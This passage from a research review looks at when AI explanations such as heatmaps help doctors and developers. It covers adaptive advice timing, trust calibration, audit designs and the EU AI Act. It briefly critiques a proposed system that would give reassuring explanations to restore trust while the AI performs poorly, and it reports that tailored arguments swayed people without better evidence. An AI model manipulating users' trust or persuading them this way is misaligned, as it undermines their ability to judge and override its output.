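$$\text{workload} = \frac{\text{theta activity at the front of the head}}{\text{alpha activity towards the back}}$$

Theta and alpha are slow brain rhythms. As mental effort increases, theta activity tends to rise at the front of the brain and alpha activity tends to fall at the back. Workload was lower with the heatmap (p = 0.034), and the effect was almost the same for experts and students (p = 0.939 for the interaction). Participants were also more willing to use the system with the heatmap (p = 0.048), with no significant interaction (p = 0.427). There was also no significant interaction for the perceived effect on work or for a brain measure of acceptance.

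The experts said the heatmap might get in the way, but their brain activity suggested slightly less effort when they had it. With only 21 people, the study could have missed a moderate interaction, although the workload result shows no sign of one. Cartocci and colleagues did not report whether the controllers made better decisions, and a lower workload doesn't imply that they did.

### Knowledge of how AI works

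Preferences are also a poor guide when people differ in AI expertise. Szymanski and colleagues (2021) compared visual and written explanations for lay and expert users. *Better Together?* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024) reports that the lay users preferred the visual explanations but performed better with the written ones. Given a choice, many would have picked the form they were more likely to misread.

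Heatmaps look easier to read than they are. A layperson may take red to mean "diseased" or "certain", a mistake a developer is less likely to make.

People with AI expertise can also read too much into an explanation. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan et al., 2024) compared how people with and without a background in AI interpreted different explanations of an AI's behaviour. Both groups placed unwarranted faith in explanations made of numbers, though for different reasons. Both also found uses that the designers had not intended. The study examined people's perceptions, so it can't show whether either group would make better decisions with explanations designed for it.

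The two heatmap studies that considered AI expertise had different results. In one, developers with more AI expertise relied more on heatmaps to find faults in a classifier. In the other, by Nguyen and colleagues, machine learning researchers gained no more from heatmaps than laypeople did when judging everyday photographs, according to Müller. Knowing how a heatmap works helps much more with questions about the model than with questions about the picture.

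People without AI expertise may need information that a heatmap can't contain. Schmude and colleagues interviewed 43 people, alone or in small groups, about an algorithm designed to predict the job prospects of unemployed people in Austria. Participants could choose from 36 short questions and answers about the algorithm's data, workings, use and context. They used the answers to solve tasks and decide whether the employment agency should use the algorithm. Earlier research had found that such users want to know how a system works, why an institution is using it and how the institution justifies its design.

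These interviews included no group with AI expertise, so they do not show that AI experts need something different. A developer deciding whether to release the same algorithm would presumably want to know its purpose too. Explanations may need to suit the decision people face more than their knowledge of AI.

Even for laypeople, no level of detail is reliably best. Schmude and colleagues cite a study in which showing people the inner workings of a simple model improved their understanding but made them feel they understood less. A later study with similar explanations found the opposite, perhaps because one concerned university admissions and the other finance.

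### Whether the need for explanations fades

People also gain expertise as they use a tool, so an explanation that suits them in the first week may be unnecessary a year later. In Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units discussed an AI that warns when a patient is likely to deteriorate. The researchers conclude that explanations help clinicians trust such a tool at first, but become less important as they gain expertise and get used to it.

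The support for this conclusion is uneven. Eleven of the 14 clinicians said that trust would grow with repeated use, accurate predictions and reflection on what happened to patients. Only two named a clinician's level of experience as a reason for needing explanations. Six named the complexity of the patient's condition or the decision, and that complexity could make an explanation useful to a senior doctor too.

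The clinicians had not experienced the change that the study describes, but were predicting how they would feel about explanations after long use. Eleven had used decision support software without AI, and the other three had never used any. The AI's predictions were correct in both example cases they discussed, which may have made the explanations seem less necessary.

Expertise in the field is also different from familiarity with the AI. A senior nurse who is new to the AI doesn't know when it tends to fail. A junior nurse who has used it for a year may know the system well but still be unable to judge an unusual patient. If the hospital installs a new version of the model, both have to learn the system again, even if the screen looks the same.

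Clinicians may also keep trusting an AI after their reasons for trusting it no longer hold. Those who stop looking at explanations because the AI has been right for months save time on most patients, but they may miss the rare case in which an explanation would have exposed an error. Researchers could test this by following clinicians for a year. Once the clinicians know the system, the researchers would remove the explanations for a randomly chosen half and compare how many of the AI's errors each half catches.

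## Should the explanation change with the person and the moment?

A hospital could show explanations to new users and withdraw them a year later, let each doctor decide when to open one, or use software to determine when to show them.

| Approach | Who chooses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed versions | The designer, in advance | Physicians see a diagnosis and a short note, and developers see heatmaps and error rates |
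| Detail on request | The user, case by case | A doctor taps a button to open a heatmap |
| Adaptive explanation | The software, case by case | The screen hides the AI's answer when the doctor is more likely to be right |

### Fixed versions and detail on request

Explanations that are fixed for each role are the easiest to test, because everyone in a role sees the same kind of screen every time. In *Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Hummel plans to develop separate explanations for people with different roles and levels of experience, but has not yet tested them. Hummel cites a study by Calisto and colleagues in which 52 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer with AI communication suited to their experience. This reduced diagnostic time and errors, especially for the less experienced. The study varied how assertive the AI's wording was, so it is only indirect evidence about heatmaps.

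Simkute (2024), in *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts*, presents a framework that goes beyond roles and matches the explanation's design to the user's expertise, the risk and the time available. The framework comes from earlier research and workshops with interface designers, not from a test of people's decisions.

Showing detail only on request avoids guessing what someone needs, but many people don't ask for it. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024), participants could click to see an AI's recommendation and explanation. People who enjoy effortful thinking clicked 52% of the time, compared with 21% for people who enjoy it less.

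People also tend to ask for explanations at the wrong moments. The neurosurgeons in Jin and colleagues' study mostly wanted them when they disagreed with the AI, which doesn't help when both make the same mistake. Spillner and colleagues suspect that people may notice that an explanation exists without considering its content, as they often do with the sources a chatbot cites. If so, even a heatmap the user never opens could make an answer seem more reliable.

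*MetaExplainer* (2025) describes a system that offers several types of explanation to suit what the user wants to know. The 20 participants in its study rated the explanations well, but only 67% were positive about whether the system met their overall needs. These ratings don't measure whether the explanations helped people make decisions.

### How an adaptive system chooses

An adaptive system needs three estimates for each case:

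- **The user's chance of being right.** It can look at the user's past answers to similar cases.
- **The AI's chance of being right.** It can use the AI's confidence score if the score is calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time.
- **The time left.** It can read this from a clock or the number of patients waiting.

The system may also detect signs that a user is stuck. *Identifying Explanation Needs* (2025) lists 17 such signs in users' behaviour and 8 in system events.

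The system can then change whether the AI gives advice, what accompanies it, and whether it appears before or after the user's own answer. A simple rule for choosing among the possible kinds of help $a$ is

$$a^* = \arg\max_a\,(v_a - c\,t_a)$$

where $v_a$ is the user's expected accuracy with that help, $t_a$ is the time it takes, and $c$ is the cost of a second. Suppose a doctor is right 75% of the time alone in 30 seconds, 82% with the AI's answer in 40 seconds, and 83% with an answer and explanation in 60 seconds. If each second costs 0.02 percentage points, the explanation is worth showing (81.8 against 81.2 for the answer alone). If each second costs 0.1 points, the answer alone is better (78 against 77).

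The difficult part is finding $v_a$, because it depends on how people react to the help as well as on how accurate the AI is. A system can learn this from logged decisions:

1. Give a group of people different kinds of help at random, and record each situation, the help and whether the person was right.
2. Sort the records into types of situation, such as "inexperienced user, uncertain AI".
3. Calculate how often people were right with each kind of help in each type of situation.
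4. Give new users the kind of help that worked best in their situation.
5. Compare this policy with fixed designs in a new experiment.

The random choice in step 1 matters because if doctors open explanations mainly for difficult cases, the log will show more errors with explanations even if the explanations help.

### Learning a policy by reinforcement

Buçinca and colleagues followed these steps using reinforcement learning, a method that learns which actions lead to the highest reward. In their task, laypeople chose the better of two exercise plans for a fictional person. The system could give no help, an explanation without a recommendation, both, or both on request. It updated its estimate $Q$ of the value of giving help $a$ in situation $s$ by

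$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big)$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next situation, $\alpha$ sets the size of each update, and $\gamma$ sets how much future rewards count. For accuracy alone, the researchers set $\gamma$ to zero and rewarded each right answer, so $Q$ became an estimate of how often people were right. They could also reward participants' later performance without help:

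$$r = (1-\lambda)\,p + \lambda\,d$$

where $p$ is 1 for a right answer now, $d$ is 1 for a right answer on a later test, and $\lambda$ sets the balance.

The log contained 24 decisions from each of 142 people. The system distinguished 64 situations and four kinds of help, so each combination had about 13 decisions on average, and the AI was wrong in about seven of them. A hospital that wanted to distinguish many diseases and types of doctor would need far more data.

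In two experiments, with 316 and 964 people, the policy trained for accuracy beat a fixed design that always showed a recommendation with an explanation. In the larger experiment, people who get less enjoyment from effortful thinking reached 77% accuracy with this policy, while the AI alone reached 73%. Policies trained to help people learn were less successful and showed no significant advantage in the larger experiment.

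But the researchers gave the system information that no real system has about whether the AI was right, and it learned to withhold much of the wrong advice. The result therefore shows what good timing could achieve if a system could recognise the AI's errors, which is the problem that explanations were supposed to help with.

### Giving advice only when it should help

In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) tested a system without this advantage. They asked 1,096 people to estimate the risk that criminal defendants would break the terms of their pretrial release. Each person judged 50 defendants and always gave their own estimate before seeing any from the algorithm. The system had used 6,250 earlier estimates to learn when the algorithm was likely to be more accurate than a person, and it showed the algorithm's estimate only in those cases. The score in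 the table is 1 minus the average error.

| When people saw the algorithm's estimate | Score |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.560 |
| Always | 0.578 |
| At random times | 0.578 |
| When the system expected it to help | 0.622 |
| Whenever it really was more accurate | 0.653 |

The system showed advice in 37% of cases and was right about whether to show it 74.1% of the time. Well-timed advice led to better results than constant advice, but randomly timed advice did not. People who saw advice less often also moved 81% of the way towards it on average, compared with 32% for people who always saw it. On a second measure, which penalises large errors more, the algorithm alone still did better than people with well-timed advice (0.801 compared with 0.781).

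Compared with constant advice, well-timed advice led to fewer errors overall but more missed violators. Among 1,000 defendants, of whom 326 would break the terms, people with well-timed advice would wrongly label about 154 as high-risk and miss about 168 violators. With constant advice, they would wrongly label about 256 and miss about 136. In an emergency department, a similar change would mean fewer false alarms but more missed diseases, which might be unacceptable even if the average error fell.

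Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, estimated each person's chance of being right more directly. Their 289 participants judged from five facts whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. After each participant had judged 20 cases alone, the system wrote down rules that reproduced their decisions, and the participant corrected the rules. For a new case, the system found ten similar ones with known answers and checked how often the rules got them right:

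$$\text{chance of being right} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\big(w_i\,c_i + (1-w_i)\times 0.5\big)$$

Here $c_i$ is 1 if the rules give the right answer for case $i$ and 0 if not, and $w_i$ is larger for more similar cases. If the rules are right in eight of the ten cases and every weight is 0.5, the estimate is 0.65. The system would then favour the person over an AI with a confidence of 0.60.

| What participants saw | Accuracy |
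|---|---|
| No AI | 72.1% |
| AI's answer and confidence | 72.0% |
| Plus the estimated chances for both | 75.8% |
| AI's answer after their own if they were likelier to be right, otherwise before it | 76.7% |
| AI's answer hidden if they were likelier to be right | 75.4% |

The AI alone was right 70% of the time, so all three new designs achieved complementarity. Only changing the order did significantly better than showing the AI's answer with its confidence (p = 0.027). Ma and colleagues had no group that always answered before seeing the AI's answer, so they can't say how much of this gain came from adapting the order and how much from making people think.

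### Learning about each person separately

A policy learned from other people may not suit a new user. The system in *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2023) therefore starts with no information about each user and learns during the session. It tries different kinds of help, records the user's errors, and looks up which kind worked best in similar cases. It also favours options it has tried less often, so that a few unlucky early results don't rule one out.

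In one task, people named animals in pictures, alone or with help from an AI or a summary of other people's answers. The researchers made the AI reliable for deer and cats, and the summary reliable for horses and frogs. People made significantly fewer errors with the best version of the personal policy than with any alternative. In the other task, people answered school and university questions with or without a language model. Most did better with the model on nearly everything, and personalising its use was no better than always showing it.

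Personal policies can thus be useful when different cases need different kinds of help, but the researchers built that pattern into the animal task. Only five people tried each policy on that task, and only ten on the other. Users also saw the right answer after every decision. The system needed this feedback to improve, but radiologists seldom get it so quickly.

### Responding to too much or too little trust

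Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, compared adaptive explanations with explanations shown every time. Laypeople answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. After each of 30 cases, participants learned the right answer and rated their trust in a simulated AI from 0 to 10. The adaptive explanations gave reasons to believe the AI's next answer if trust was below 5, and reasons it might be wrong if trust was above 8.

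Doctors' trust in the AI affected their decisions. When they had first disagreed with the AI, they switched to 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high, compared with 8% if it was lower. In these cases, they also rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses if their trust was low, compared with 40% if it was higher.

People rejected good advice less often when they saw explanations supporting the advice at moments of low trust, and accepted bad advice less often when they saw explanations opposing it at moments of high trust. Showing the same explanations all the time worked less well, and constant supporting explanations made doctors less accurate. This is the best evidence so far that the timing of an explanation matters, though each condition had only 20 doctors or 30 laypeople.

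The method would be hard to use in an emergency. People who saw a supporting explanation had to wait 15 seconds before answering. A ten-second pause without any explanation also reduced overreliance when trust was high. Doctors would also have to keep reporting their trust, because attempts to infer it from behaviour worked poorly. No method tested had an F1 score above 0.5 (1 is perfect) for detecting high or low trust.

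*Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments* (Fernando, Nakisa and colleagues, 2025) proposes inferring trust from brain activity, heart signals and eye movements instead. The system would shorten explanations when mental load is high and give calming ones early when the user is stressed. The framework is conceptual and has not been tested with users. One of its rules also seems dangerous, because it suggests reassuring explanations to restore trust when the AI performs poorly, even though the user may then be right to trust the AI less.

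None of these experiments adapted a Grad-CAM heatmap. They show that better timing can improve decisions, but not that it would make heatmaps useful.

### What adaptation costs

An adaptive system can be wrong about the user as well as about the case. In Ma and colleagues' study, estimates of people's accuracy correlated only moderately with their actual accuracy (0.482). When the system hid the AI's answer because the person seemed more likely to be right, but the AI was right, people did worse than with the designs that showed the answer. Body signals are also ambiguous, since a calm user may have stopped checking.

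A changing screen is also harder to interpret. If a heatmap is missing, a doctor might think the AI is unsure, the scan is normal or the software has failed. Users who infer that the AI gives advice only when it is confident may trust that advice too much. Nobody in these experiments used an adaptive system for months, so it is unclear whether people would get used to it.

Personal information can also make advice more persuasive without making it better. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an AI gave everyone the same recommendation and evidence, but tailored its arguments to some people's circumstances. With tailored arguments, 59.2% of people reconsidered their decision, compared with 35.0% without them. There was no detectable change in how people rated the AI, so a hospital that only surveyed its staff would miss such an effect.

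Finally, a system that estimates a doctor's skill keeps a record of the doctor's mistakes, which an employer might want to use for other purposes. Sensors that read emotions also raise a legal problem, because the EU has banned emotion recognition at work since 2 February 2025, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The law allows exceptions for medical and safety reasons, but a hospital would need to show that its system qualifies.

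### An emergency physician with two minutes

Suppose an emergency physician has two minutes to read a chest X-ray. The AI has to finish its analysis before the physician opens the image, since the AI in Carlile and colleagues' deployment took four minutes on average. The table gives a reasonable design for this case and the basis for each choice.

| When | What the screen shows | Basis |
|---|---|---|
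| First 20 to 30 seconds | The X-ray, with buttons for a quick first answer | Tested on laypeople solving puzzles under time pressure; inferred for X-rays |
| At once, if the AI detects something that needs treatment within minutes | A warning that names the finding and its location | Inferred |
| After the first answer | The AI's answer and one feature to check, such as a blunted angle at the bottom of the lung | Tested on doctors and students without a deadline, with no clear gain in accuracy; inferred for urgent cases |
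| On request, if the AI reports a finding | A heatmap | Inferred from neurosurgeons' requests |
| If the AI reports no finding | No heatmap | Inferred from searches for Waldo, where heatmaps made people more likely to accept that he was absent |

The design is the same for every physician, regardless of skill, trust or stress, because no experiment has shown that adapting to these helps people read images under time pressure. Physicians normally answer before seeing the AI's output, but the warning appears first because 20 seconds may matter more than independent judgement if a patient's lung has collapsed. The screen should include a confidence score only if the hospital has checked on its own patients that the score is lower when the AI is wrong, though this is also an inference.

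Before use, the hospital should test the design in a simulation, where wrong answers can't harm anyone. Physicians would read X-rays with a two-minute limit and ordinary interruptions. A random third would work without AI, a third would see only the AI's answer, and a third would use the full design. The AI should make deliberate errors, including a missed collapsed lung, pneumonia reported in a healthy patient, and a real abnormality given the wrong name but a sensible heatmap. Some errors should contradict most physicians' first impression, because Spillner and colleagues point out that when people form an opinion quickly, the content of an explanation may matter only if the AI contradicts that opinion. Others should match mistakes that physicians commonly make.

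The main outcome should be how often physicians recover from the AI's errors, not how much they trust it, as Cohen and colleagues also recommend. To detect a fall in overreliance from 50% to 40%, the hospital would need about 390 decisions in each AI-assisted group on cases where the AI is wrong. If each physician sees ten such cases, that requires 39 physicians per group, and probably more because one person's decisions tend to be alike. If the AI is normally right 90% of the time, each physician would have to read 100 X-rays to see ten errors at that rate. This could take more than three hours, so it would need several sessions.

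If physicians accept more wrong answers with the full design than with the AI's answer alone, the hospital should leave the explanation out, even if average accuracy rises slightly.

### A developer with a week

A developer auditing the same model needs to find out how it fails and has time to study and alter many images. There is little reason to hide anything from the developer or to let software choose what they see.

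| When | What the developer should see | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Error rates by hospital, X-ray machine and patient group | Inferred; developers have stopped searching after finding one fault in a few images |
| Day 2 | Heatmaps for a random sample of right and wrong answers | Tested on photographs, where heatmaps exposed reliance on backgrounds; inferred for X-rays |
| Days 3 and 4 | The model's answers before and after edits, such as erasing a hospital's marking or adding a tube | Supported by calculation for watermarks; inferred for X-rays |
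| Day 5 | New X-rays chosen to disprove the developer's explanation of each fault | Inferred |

The developer should choose between Grad-CAM and HiResCAM based on the network's final layers, as Draelos and Carin recommend. A developer may still misinterpret an exact map.

The test before use should check whether the audit finds planted faults. A colleague could train one sound copy of the model and several faulty ones. One faulty copy might detect collapsed lungs by the tubes used to treat them, and so give wrong answers for untreated patients. Another might rely on a blur that is hard to see. Developers who don't know which copies are faulty would audit them, some with heatmaps and some without. The colleague would count the faults they find and how often they reject the sound copy.

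Adebayo and colleagues have tested planted faults in other networks, but applying the method to this audit is an inference. Their results suggest that the blur will be the hardest fault to find and that heatmaps may lead developers to suspect the sound copy. If only one developer is available, they could audit half the copies with heatmaps and half without. This would show whether the audit misses obvious faults, but it would not reliably show whether the heatmaps help.

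### What the EU AI Act asks

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits and interpret, disregard or override its output. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much. The article does not require heatmaps or adaptive explanations.

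Teaching doctors about AI may not be enough to prevent overreliance, since Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues' videos about AI had no significant effect on radiologists' decisions. A simulation in which the system gives wrong answers would give a hospital much better evidence that its doctors can override it.

An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the rules for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The later date would normally apply to an AI that reads chest X-rays. According to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026), organisations that use high-risk systems will also have specific duties on staff competence and training.
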